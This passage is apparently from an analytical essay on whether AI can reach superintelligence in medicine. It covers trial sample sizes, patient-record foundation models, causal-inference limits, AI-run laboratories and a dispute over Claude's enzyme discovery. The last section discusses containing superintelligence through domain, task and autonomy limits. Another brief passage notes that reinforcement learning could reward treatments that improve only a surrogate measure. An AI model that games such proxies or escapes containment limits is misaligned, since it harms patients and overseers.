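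### The same loop for a cancer treatment

Now suppose the question is whether a patient who has had surgery for colon cancer should receive chemotherapy A or B. Among patients like her, 80% survive for five years with A and 82% with B, but nobody knows this yet. The model writes eight recommendations, five for A and three for B. The loop stops there, because no program can work out which recommendations are right.

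If a model recommends several different treatments for a patient, her doctors can give her one and wait five years for the result. That result can be used to score only the recommendation they followed, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. In the same five years, a program that checked one mathematics answer per second would have scored about 158 million answers.

Her result would also depend mostly on luck. If 1,000 pairs of similar patients were treated, with one patient in each pair receiving A and the other B, both patients would survive or both would die in about 692 pairs. Only the patient on B would survive in about 164 pairs, and only the patient on A in about 144. A model trained on a handful of these results would be almost as likely to favor the worse treatment as the better one.

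Doctors also can't give patients a treatment they believe is worse so that a model can learn from the result. Somebody would have to run a trial in which patients consent and experts are unsure which treatment is better.

### What one clinical answer costs

The standard formula for the size of such a trial is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. For survival rates of 80% and 82%, the formula gives

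n = 7.85 · (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,000

The trial therefore needs about 12,000 patients, followed for five years, to settle one question with two possible answers. Cheng and colleagues trained their small models on 48,000 mathematics problems. That many trials of this size would need 576 million patients, roughly the number of people who develop cancer worldwide in 29 years.

The number of patients depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

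| Survival with A | Survival with B | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | about 24,600 |
| 80% | 82% | about 6,000 |
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |
| 80% | 90% | about 200 |

A system that proposed treatments with very large benefits could learn whether they worked from fairly few patients, while one that made small improvements to existing care would need many more. Even a superintelligence, if it knew only which of two drugs each patient took and who survived, would need as many patients as a human statistician to tell which drug was better. It could manage with fewer only by using other information, such as how the drugs work.

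The delay is much shorter in some parts of medicine. Blood sugar shows within days whether an insulin dose was right, and surgery can confirm a diagnosis of appendicitis the same evening. Developers could build a feedback loop close to the one used in mathematics for such decisions. Cancer, dementia and heart disease are harder because the outcomes patients care about most take years to appear.

### Protein structure, where the check already existed

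Reis-Filho and Chang point out that one problem in biology, predicting protein shapes with systems such as AlphaFold, is also near the mathematical end of the range. Laboratories had measured these shapes over five decades and deposited them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Developers could train on the archive and compare each prediction with the measured shape.

A predicted protein structure can be scored against the measured one with simple arithmetic. One common score averages the shares of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with shares of 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% scores about 84. The organisers of CASP, a long-running contest in structure prediction, test entrants on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so a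 model cannot succeed by memory. AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 contest was above 90.

The feedback was slow to produce here too, since determining one structure could take a laboratory months or years, but other scientists had already done that work for their own reasons. The results also remain useful, because a structure determined correctly in 1990 is still correct, whereas a survival rate from 1990 reflects the surgery, drugs and scans of its time.

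Reis-Filho and Chang describe protein structure prediction as the one area of biology where scaling has prevailed, because the environment for it already existed. AlphaFold only partly supports scaling, though, because AlphaFold 2 had fewer than 100 million parameters and a network designed specifically for proteins. It is better evidence for the value of a large data archive and a reliable way to check predictions.

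### Substitutes for the outcome

Several substitutes could restart the feedback loop in the rest of medicine. One is to have physicians write scoring rules, as they did for HealthBench, and let another model apply them in seconds. Training on these rules could even make a model slightly better than the doctors who wrote them, because a model that followed every rule every time would be more consistent than any doctor. But doctors who wrote a rule for the colon cancer patient would have no reason to prefer B.

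Experts also struggle to put their judgement into rules. According to Reis-Filho and Chang, different people or programs applying an expert's written principles reach the same judgement only about three quarters of the time. They recommend having non-experts label many cases and sending the expert only the disagreements, which raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.7% in one published test. This makes expert judgement easier to copy, but the training target is still the expert's opinion.

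*OpenTumorBoard* (2026) has the same limit. It is a benchmark of 611 cancer cases, which its developers transcribed from YouTube recordings of meetings where specialists from different fields agree on a patient's treatment. A model gets credit for reaching the specialists' recommendation, whether or not it was the best one for the patient. A model that learned to match these discussions might still give a small hospital the advice of a large one.

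A surrogate outcome is an early measurement, such as whether a tumour shrinks, that stands in for a later result. If A shrank tumours in 40% of patients and B in 50%, a trial would need about 385 patients per group and could finish within months. But a surrogate can improve while patients do worse. Around 1990, an American trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. Reinforcement learning would make this problem worse, because it rewards whatever raises the score, including treatments that improve only the surrogate.

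Simulated patients can respond immediately. They work well for practising diagnosis, because the simulator's designer knows which disease the patient has. To practise treatment, the simulator must also correctly predict how the patient would respond to each option. *TwinWeaver* (2026) describes a model, trained on data from 93,054 real patients with 20 types of cancer, that simulates the course of a cancer patient's illness. A second model could practise on such simulations as often as its developers liked, but it would also be trained on the first model's mistakes about treatments.

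Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts diseases, on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They then trained a second version only on life histories that the first had generated. The second version had an AUC of 0.74, about three percentage points below the original. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who develops a disease than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The simulated life histories preserved most of what the original had learned, which is useful for protecting privacy, but added nothing to it.

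### Training on patient records

Patient records are medicine's closest equivalent to the Protein Data Bank. They already cover the treatment of millions of people and the years that followed, so a developer who trains on them does not have to wait for the results.

The usual method, borrowed from language models, is to turn each patient's record into a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or the passage of six months, and train a network to predict the next one. The record supplies the correct answer because it shows what came next. To estimate a patient's risk of an outcome, the model generates many possible futures, and software counts how many include it. If 12 of 60 futures include a stroke within two years, the estimated risk is 20%.

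In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained three models, called Comet, on data from 118 million patients. The team came mainly from Microsoft and Epic Systems, which makes the record software that many American hospitals use. The models had 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and the team tested them on 78 tasks, such as predicting readmission to hospital. On most tasks, the largest model matched or beat models built for that task, without task-specific training. It did worse than the single-task models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and other diagnoses in patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers do not know why.

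Apollo covers fewer patients but more kinds of data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, trained it on about 25 billion records, including images and doctors' notes, from 7.2 million patients of one American hospital system. They tested it on 322 tasks using 1.4 million other patients. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026) reports that Apollo predicted death from melanoma with an AUC of 0.87. It also notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that a model from one hospital network may not work as well elsewhere.

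Shmatko's team tested Delphi-2M, without changes, on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned was about disease, not British record-keeping.

Some of what Delphi-2M learned was about record-keeping, however. It predicted a rate of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, eight times as high in people whose history included any other hospital record as in people whose history did not. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, so part of the difference may reflect whose hospital data the UK Biobank had. Training on records rewards a model for predicting what somebody will write down, which usually, but not always, matches what happens to the patient.

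The records also show results only for the treatments patients received, and doctors choose treatments based on factors that affect the results. A model trained on them can therefore forecast a patient's future under ordinary care much more easily than it can compare treatments.

### Does accuracy still rise with more records?

In models trained on patient records, loss seems to fall with size much as it does in models trained on text. Waxler and colleagues found that the best model size and number of training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of the available computation. With a hundred times as much computation, the best model is about 11 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many tokens. As the loss fell, scores on clinical tasks rose along an S-shaped curve, and most had not levelled off at 1 billion parameters.

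With smaller datasets, making a model larger stops helping much sooner. Shmatko's team found that the best model size for the UK Biobank's 400,000 people was only about 2 million parameters. In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the records of about 217,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Their models improved with size up to 28 million parameters, then stopped improving for lack of data.

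The most recent evidence is more mixed. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe Epic's successor to the largest Comet model. It has 4.3 billion parameters, and its training used 172 million patients and 2.2 times as much computation. These are the changes for adults:

| Task | Older model (1 billion parameters) | Newer model (4.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting laboratory values after a change of treatment | Baseline | Average error 18% to 46% lower |
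| Readmission within 30 days | AUC 0.772 | AUC 0.799 |
| Length of hospital stay | Average error 2.85 days | Average error 2.77 days |
| Six new diseases within two years | Baseline | AUC from 1.7% lower to 1.9% higher |

The large gain on laboratory values is probably due largely to a change in how the data were encoded. The older model sorted each result into one of ten equal groups, so a mildly raised value and a critical one could become the same token. The newer model uses 30 groups, with finer distinctions at the extremes. Nagarathnam and colleagues say their comparison cannot separate the effect of this change from that of scale.

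The model was four times as large but hardly better at predicting new diseases. This may be because accuracy is approaching the limit set by the information in the record. A heart attack two years from now depends partly on things no hospital has written down. Shmatko's results also suggest a similar limit. In simulations that started at age 60, Delphi-2M correctly predicted about 17% of diagnoses in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years. Predictions from age and sex alone got 12% to 13% right. But Epic changed too many things at once for anyone to conclude that scaling has stopped working for these tasks.

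The supply of patients is a firmer constraint. Epic's latest analysis found that the best ratio was about 75 training tokens per parameter, down from about 1,000 in the earlier study, partly because of better training methods. At that ratio, the 289 billion tokens in the new training set suit a model of about 3.9 billion parameters, close to the size of the one Epic built. A model ten times as large would need nearly 3 trillion tokens. Epic's database already covers more than 300 million patients, so adding more Americans cannot make it ten times larger.

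More data would have to come from longer or more detailed records, or from other countries. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) combined the records of over 3 million people in Taiwan with those of 2 million Americans, after converting both to the same medical codes.

### Measurements that text does not contain

Adding detail to records means including measurements that language models have barely been trained on. A pathology slide is a thin slice of tissue that a scanner turns into an image of up to 10 billion pixels, about 100,000 on each side. Each pixel covers roughly a quarter of a micrometre, and a typical cell is about 10 micrometres wide. If software shrinks the slide to 1,000 pixels on each side to suit an ordinary image model, each pixel covers 25 micrometres, so the image loses individual cells and the model can't recover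 them by reasoning.

*OncoTriad-QA* (2026) reports that many medical image models work from such reduced copies. Its own model, OncoVLM, uses a separate network, called an encoder, for each kind of data to turn full-size slides, scans and genetic sequences into numbers that a language model can use.

Some useful features of a slide are also missing from the text that accompanies it. Reis-Filho and Chang give the example of a method that compares the amount of a protein called TROP2 on the surface of each tumour cell with the amount inside. Pathologists cannot judge this reliably by eye, so a model trained on their reports could not have learned it. In a lung cancer trial, this measurement predicted which patients would do better on a drug that targets TROP2. In 2025 the FDA gave a test based on it "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up review but is not approval.

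### Order and spacing in time

The time between medical events matters as well as their order, but the text used to train language models gives only the order of words. A blood marker that doubles in three months may signal a fast-growing cancer, while the same rise over ten years may mean very little.

The simplest solution is to write the time gaps into the sequence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 13 tokens for intervals from five minutes to six months. A gap of 1.4 years becomes three six-month tokens, or 1.5 years. *Discriminative Representation Learning for Clinical Prediction* (2026) notes that this approach relies on the tokens to capture irregular timing. Epic's developers also had to decide when an event happened. Their older model had access to a laboratory result from the moment a nurse drew the blood, before any doctor knew it. The newer one records the sample and the result separately.

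Delphi-2M treats time as a continuous quantity. Its developers replaced each event's position in the sequence with the person's age, and trained the network to estimate a rate for every disease. If λᵢ is the rate of disease i and Λ is the sum of all the rates, then

average wait until the next event = 1 / Λ

chance that the next event is disease i = λᵢ / Λ

Suppose a person's rates are 0.06 a year for high blood pressure, 0.04 for arthritis and 0.10 for everything else. Their total, Λ, is 0.2 a year, so the average wait for the next diagnosis is five years, and that diagnosis has a 30% chance of being high blood pressure. The model recalculates the rates after each new event.

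Once the team added regular "no event" tokens to the data, a standard language-model design ranked people by risk almost as well as the new one. The new design's main advantage was that it gave consistent estimates of when events would happen.

### New ideas or the right data

The evidence on slides and timing mostly favours better data and careful engineering. Slide encoders are familiar neural networks trained on images that hospitals already have or could scan. Time tokens change the input, and Delphi-2M's continuous version modestly changes an existing design. None of these methods needed a new principle of learning. Training bigger general models on more text would not have been enough, because the text did not contain the missing information.

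Predicting how a patient would respond to a treatment nobody gave them is a harder problem. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) includes this ability in its definition of a medical world model, since an ordinary generative model only has to produce plausible records. Reis-Filho and Chang want such forecasts to cover treatment A, treatment B and no treatment. A new architecture might make better use of the evidence on these responses, but someone would still have to collect it.

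Better measurements could greatly reduce the number of patients needed to produce that evidence. Suppose chemotherapy B helps only the 20% of patients whose tumours have a certain feature, and raises their five-year survival from 80% to 90%. Across all patients, survival rises from 80% to 82%, and a trial needs about 6,000 people per group. If researchers can identify the feature on a slide, they can enrol only patients who have it, and need about 200 per group. To find those 400 patients, they would have to screen about 2,000 people, a sixth of the number in the original trial. The result would still take five years, and researchers would first have to suspect that the feature mattered.

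## Can new treatments be found without new experiments?

A model trained on patient records can forecast what will happen to a patient under ordinary care. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the outcome would change with different care, and even an accurate forecast does not show this. For example, tobacco-stained fingers predict lung cancer, but scrubbing them does not lower the risk.

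A sufficiently intelligent system might find new treatments in data that hospitals already hold if records alone can show what treatments do. Otherwise, finding them requires new experiments, and medicine can advance only as fast as those experiments do.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have a mild form of a disease and 1,000 have a severe form. Doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases:

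| Patients | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet 25% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. The treated patients do worse overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. This distortion, called confounding, arises when the patients who get a treatment differ beforehand from those who do not.

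If the hospital recorded severity, the correction is simple. Half of all patients are mild and half are severe, so the death rates in the two groups should count equally:

- If everyone received the drug: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%
- If nobody received it: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

The drug therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. Statisticians write the corrected figure as P(death | do(drug)), where "do" means that somebody gives the drug to everyone, regardless of how ill they are. The uncorrected figure, P(death | drug), is the death rate among those who happened to get it. The formulas differ only in their last term:

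P(death | do(drug)) = Σ P(death | drug, s) · P(s), summed over each severity s

P(death | drug) = Σ P(death | drug, s) · P(s | drug), summed over each severity s

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity, so only the bottom row of the table is available. The same row could have come from a different hospital, where all 2,000 patients were equally ill, doctors tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and the drug was poisonous. Treating all 2,000 patients instead of none would save 150 lives at the first hospital but cause 180 more deaths at the second. Ten million more records like these would make the estimates of 25% and 16% more precise, but even a larger or more intelligent model could not tell from the records alone which hospital they came from.

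The records do rule out some possibilities. If everyone had received the drug, the 250 treated patients who died would still have died, and anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 untreated patients might have died, so the death rate would have been between 12.5% and 62.5%. By the same reasoning, it would have been between 8% and 58% if nobody had received the drug. The drug could therefore lower the death rate by as much as 45.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 54.5. Narrowing that range requires information from outside the records.

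### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general version of this result. They named the hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three levels:

1. Seeing: what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
2. Doing: if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
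3. Imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Their theorem is that information from one level almost never settles the questions on a higher one. In particular, seeing never settles every question about doing. For any set of causes that produces a given pattern of observations, another set would produce the same pattern but respond differently when somebody intervenes, as the two hospitals do. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of data or computing time removes this limit.

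Even a perfect experiment may not show what would have happened to each patient under a different treatment. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 40 of every 100 patients die without a drug and 30 die with it. The drug may have saved 10 people and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 30 and killed 20 who would otherwise have lived. The trial result is the same in both cases, but in the second a doctor would want to know who the 20 are. Trials in narrower groups of patients can help, but nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it to compare the results.

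The theorem applies equally to AI and human researchers. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that many causal conclusions are still possible once researchers add assumptions about how the system they are studying works, as do Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) in *Causal Inference*. In the drug example, the assumption is that nothing except severity influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. The records can't confirm that, so the question is where an AI system could get reliable assumptions.

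### Hormone replacement therapy

The best-known case of records misleading doctors is hormone replacement therapy, which relieves the symptoms of menopause. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because doctors believed the therapy protected the heart. A 1998 analysis of many observational studies estimated that women taking combined oestrogen and progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than other women.

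In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported a randomised trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women. Coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as common among women taking hormones as among those taking a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), and stroke was 1.41 times as common. Prentice, Langer and colleagues estimate in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* that observational research had pointed to a 40% to 50% reduction in heart disease.

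Confounding is the usual explanation, because women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier than those who did not. But the epidemiological article *Point* gives timing as the main explanation. The therapy raises the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, and the observational studies had started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past those years.

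A separate trial, in women who already had coronary disease, found a similar pattern over time. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, reports that the rate of coronary events with hormones was 1.52 times the placebo rate in the first year, 0.67 times in the fourth and fifth, and 0.99 times over the whole trial. Counting only from year four would have shown a reduction of a third, about what the observational studies reported. The match is partly coincidence, since these women were older and sicker than most hormone users. The late benefit may not be real, because if hormones harm the most vulnerable women early, those who remain will look unusually healthy.

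When researchers reanalysed the Women's Health Initiative's observational data, grouping the women by how long they had been taking hormones, the results for heart disease agreed with the trial. The data had contained much of the answer, but researchers found the right way to analyse them only after the trial had shown that something was wrong.

### Imitating a trial from records

Epidemiologists have since turned this lesson into a method called target trial emulation. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* uses hormone therapy to explain it. The researcher describes the trial they would run if they could, and then looks for its equivalent in the records:

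1. Include only patients who could have joined the trial, which here means women not already taking hormones.
2. Compare women who start the therapy with similar women who do not start it, or who start a different drug.
3. Begin counting heart attacks for both groups from the same moment.
4. Adjust for recorded differences between the groups, as in the drug example.

The method removes the timing error completely, but the adjustment in the last step depends on accurate records. Suppose the hospital in the drug example had recorded severity but got it wrong for one patient in ten. The same correction would then give a death rate of 21.0% with the drug and 20.8% without it, even though the drug prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients.

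The method's supporters can point to a fairly good record. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* cites a 1982 study that found a bias in comparisons with past patients that statistics apparently couldn't correct. But it also cites a later review of 99 studies on five clinical topics, in which the average results of observational studies were "remarkably similar" to those of randomised trials. Agreement on average is reassuring for a single question, but a system that ran thousands of these analyses to find new treatments would tend to pick out the most impressive results, and those would be wrong more often than the rest.

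When trials and observational studies disagree, the observational studies aren't always wrong. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compared 26 trials with 47 observational studies. Only the observational studies found fewer heart attacks among users (0.79 times the risk), but the women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so the therapy may have affected the two groups differently.

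A very capable system could do better than today's researchers in two ways. It could read doctors' notes, which often describe how ill a patient looked even when no column records it. It could also look for accidents that work like experiments. Suppose the hospital that never recorded severity, where 20.5% of patients normally die, ran out of the drug for a month. During the shortage, 25% will die if the drug helps, as in the first version of the example, but only 16% will die if it is poisonous. The shortage distinguishes the two hospitals because doctors' judgement didn't affect who got the drug that month. The theorem still holds, since the shortage was an intervention, even though nobody planned it.

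### Experiments that somebody has already run

Language models learn from experiments as well as observation, because their training text includes the published results of many trials and laboratory experiments. These results belong to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. A model trained on reports of the Women's Health Initiative, for example, can state what hormones did to the women in that study. Models can also use what biologists know about mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues note that when scientists know the mechanisms, as they sometimes do in molecular biology, they can compute the effect of an intervention directly.

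Old experiments can also be used to answer new questions. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) reviews methods for combining data collected in different populations and under different conditions. In the simplest case, a trial finds that a drug prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients with mild disease and 10 per 100 with severe disease. A hospital where 80% of patients have severe disease can then expect the drug to prevent 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 deaths per 100 patients without running its own trial, provided that severity is the only difference from the trial that changes the drug's effect.

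Nobody has read all the trials in medicine, and a system that had might combine two results that no person had put together. This is the best argument that such a system could find new uses for existing treatments without new experiments. The argument is weaker for new drugs, which have no trials behind them. The published record also has gaps. If 20 teams test a useless drug, about one of them will see a significant effect by chance, and if only that team publishes, a model will learn that the drug has an effect. Reis-Filho and Chang therefore want negative results to be as easy for AI systems to find and use as positive ones.

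### What AI-run laboratories have done

The most ambitious reply is that a system can run the experiments itself. Reis-Filho and Chang describe two early examples. In the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents built a process for designing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) and produced 92 candidates, some of which bound to their targets in laboratory tests. SAMPLE went further by connecting a design program to robots that made and tested enzymes. The program used the measurements to design each new batch, and the enzymes gradually became more heat-tolerant.

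Reis-Filho and Chang call both cases proofs of principle because an experiment could give a clear answer quickly, which most treatment trials do not.

They also argue that a discovery system should choose the experiments that best distinguish between competing explanations, not the ones most likely to confirm its favourite. Suppose explanations A and B are equally likely. One experiment comes out positive 90% of the time if A is true and 80% if B is true. Another comes out positive 90% of the time if A is true and 10% if B is true. The first has an 85% chance of a positive result, but that result would raise confidence in A only from 50% to 53%. The second has a 50% chance of a positive result, which would raise confidence in A to 90%. A system rewarded for positive results would run the first experiment, although it would learn much more from the second.

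Reis-Filho and Chang's replay of 20 drug-development decisions tested the agents' judgement without new experiments. Where the agents did better than the companies, the model's ability probably made the difference, because the companies had the same evidence. Where the agents repeated a failure, the problem was a missing experiment. A replay cannot produce the result of an experiment that the company never ran, so it can't show whether agents that chose their own experiments would have avoided the failures.

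Anthropic says its models designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, and that the models beat human experts on some of those targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but the results have not been peer reviewed. Anthropic notes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

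### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

Anthropic made a better-publicised claim on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company said its model had found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The claim concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and build DNA with the matching sequence.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, says Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of these enzymes and asked them to find more in DNA databases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of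 new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that one of the genes, found in viruses that infect bacteria, was next to a series of short, repeated stretches of DNA. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, has a similar arrangement. Anthropic named the system ART.

The agents then reused data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers, who were not studying ART, had recorded the RNA produced while one of these viruses infected bacteria. The data showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found the small RNA molecules there too. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these molecules or that the system can edit genes.

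Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He and his colleagues had used Claude throughout and shared with it a draft of his dissertation, an unpublished manuscript and their analysis of the 2022 data. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

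NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company's claim is about the repeats beside it, which Mestre says his group recognised more than a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as saying he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

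No public evidence shows that Mestre's material reached the model. Anthropic's report left out the exact prompts, so outsiders also cannot tell how much the scientists steered the search. Reis-Filho and Chang's first test for any AI discovery is whether people can trace every input and so distinguish the discovery from retrieval, memorisation or contamination. Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would help meet that test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells Claude to researchers and expects to go public.

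Even by Anthropic's account, the agents probably found something that people had already found, though much faster. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the agents are original and better evidence that they are fast. Finkelstein thinks AI excels at searching for a needle in a haystack, not at the "imaginative breakthrough".

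### Where the limit lies

The enzyme system now needs laboratory work, since nobody knows what it does. CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, describes a similar bottleneck for viruses designed by AI. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. A mixture of these viruses overcame bacteria resistant to the natural virus used as the template, which a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do. CAS says the remaining barrier to using such viruses as treatments is less computing than building them and testing which ones work.

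Anthropic has also described interpretation as the bottleneck. In February 2026, its *Societal Impacts* argued that biology produces data faster than people can interpret it, and that the difficulty of turning those data into validated insights holds research back. Both claims can be true at different stages. Interpretation is a bottleneck when a laboratory has sequenced millions of genes that nobody has looked at, but once a system has produced a list of promising drugs, the delay is in testing them.

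A rough calculation shows how much a better model could contribute at the testing stage:

successful treatments = number of trials × share of trials that succeed

About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually reaches the market. If a superintelligence proposed only drugs that would succeed, the same number of trials would produce about ten times as many treatments. This is an upper limit, because some drugs fail for reasons that nobody could have known from the evidence available beforehand. No trial would finish any sooner, and any further gain would need more or faster trials. Anthropic's head of life sciences told Tech Brew in November 2025 that better drug design would leave "90 steps" between a new drug and the market, and that it was too early to judge the first AI-designed drugs then entering trials.

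The history of CRISPR shows both kinds of delay. Researchers first noticed the repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the stretches between the repeats with sequence databases and found pieces of viruses, which suggested a bacterial immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, the gene-editing tool followed in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. A system that searched databases continuously might have shortened the first 18 years, although only once the databases contained the matching viral sequences. It would have had much less effect on the years of clinical trials.

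As models improve, the limit on finding most new treatments is likely to shift from the models to the experiments, as it already has in some areas of biology. A model can produce thousands of plausible mechanisms and drug targets in a day, which Reis-Filho and Chang expect to result in "AI hypothesis slop" unless somebody can weed out the weak ones. Now that new and plausible ideas are easy to produce, the more valuable kind of creativity is finding a quicker or more informative way to learn whether an idea is true.

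A superintelligence could speed up experiments by inventing better ones. Reis-Filho and Chang want more work on patients' own cells, miniature organs grown in the laboratory and chips that imitate organs. These systems could answer questions in weeks that take years to answer in patients. But someone would first have to show that the answers match what happens to patients, and that comparison takes as long as the disease takes to run its course.

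## Would limiting superintelligence to medicine make it safer?

Suleyman argues for medical superintelligence on grounds of safety as well as health. He calls Microsoft's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that works on particular problems and stays under human control. In his November 2025 post, he argued that a series of domain-specific superintelligences "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a system designed to beat people at everything.

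Containment means setting and enforcing limits on what a system can do. Alignment means getting it to act on human values and in people's interests. Suleyman thinks containment has to come first, because "you can't steer something you can't control", as he wrote in a January 2026 post reported in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026).

Suleyman argues that a medical superintelligence would be safer because it would work on a bounded problem such as diagnosis, its makers would restrict how far it could act on its own, and people would stay in charge. A general superintelligence would keep improving itself, so people would have to keep containing and aligning it forever. He says that nobody he has met, including AI developers and safety researchers, has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee its safety. He wants to limit the domain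 to get much of the benefit before somebody finds an answer.

He makes the claim in a strong and a weak form. In one passage, he says humanist superintelligence provides the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks". In another, he only hopes it can avoid some of the risks. He supports neither form with an experiment, and the weak one is much easier to defend. His list of uses also includes an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which is hard to describe as a bounded domain.

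### Limits on subject, task and autonomy

Other writers have proposed limits that do not depend on the subject. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people can have superhuman abilities without building a superhuman agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. They could use many AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might read scans and another design molecules. Developers could even divide the work of improving AI this way, so that progress became very fast without any single system rewriting itself.

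In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems that are high in all three. Systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls tool AI, can still be very powerful. To enforce this ban, he proposes legal caps on the computation used to train and run models.

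A medical system could fall within both limits or outside them. A program that reads a scan, reports what it finds and stops is a bounded service and a tool. A system that follows a patient for decades, remembers everything and decides for itself when to act is not a bounded service, even if it only does medicine. It would also be highly autonomous and intelligent, and probably fairly general, because medicine covers so many kinds of work. Restricting autonomy would therefore contribute much more to the safety of Suleyman's proposal than restricting the subject.

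Drexler's limits suit answering questions better than managing patients, because patient care often has no natural end. A hospital could keep the services separate by having a doctor decide what happens after each one finishes. But this would be slower, and the hospital would be tempted to let an orchestrator connect them instead. If the connected services ran for years without a person involved, they would behave much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

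### Medical systems that run on general models

Today's most capable medical systems can do more than medicine. MAI-DxO and MIRA both run on general models, which can also write software, draft contracts and argue about politics. Developers limit these systems to medicine through the instructions they give the model and the permissions the surrounding software grants it.

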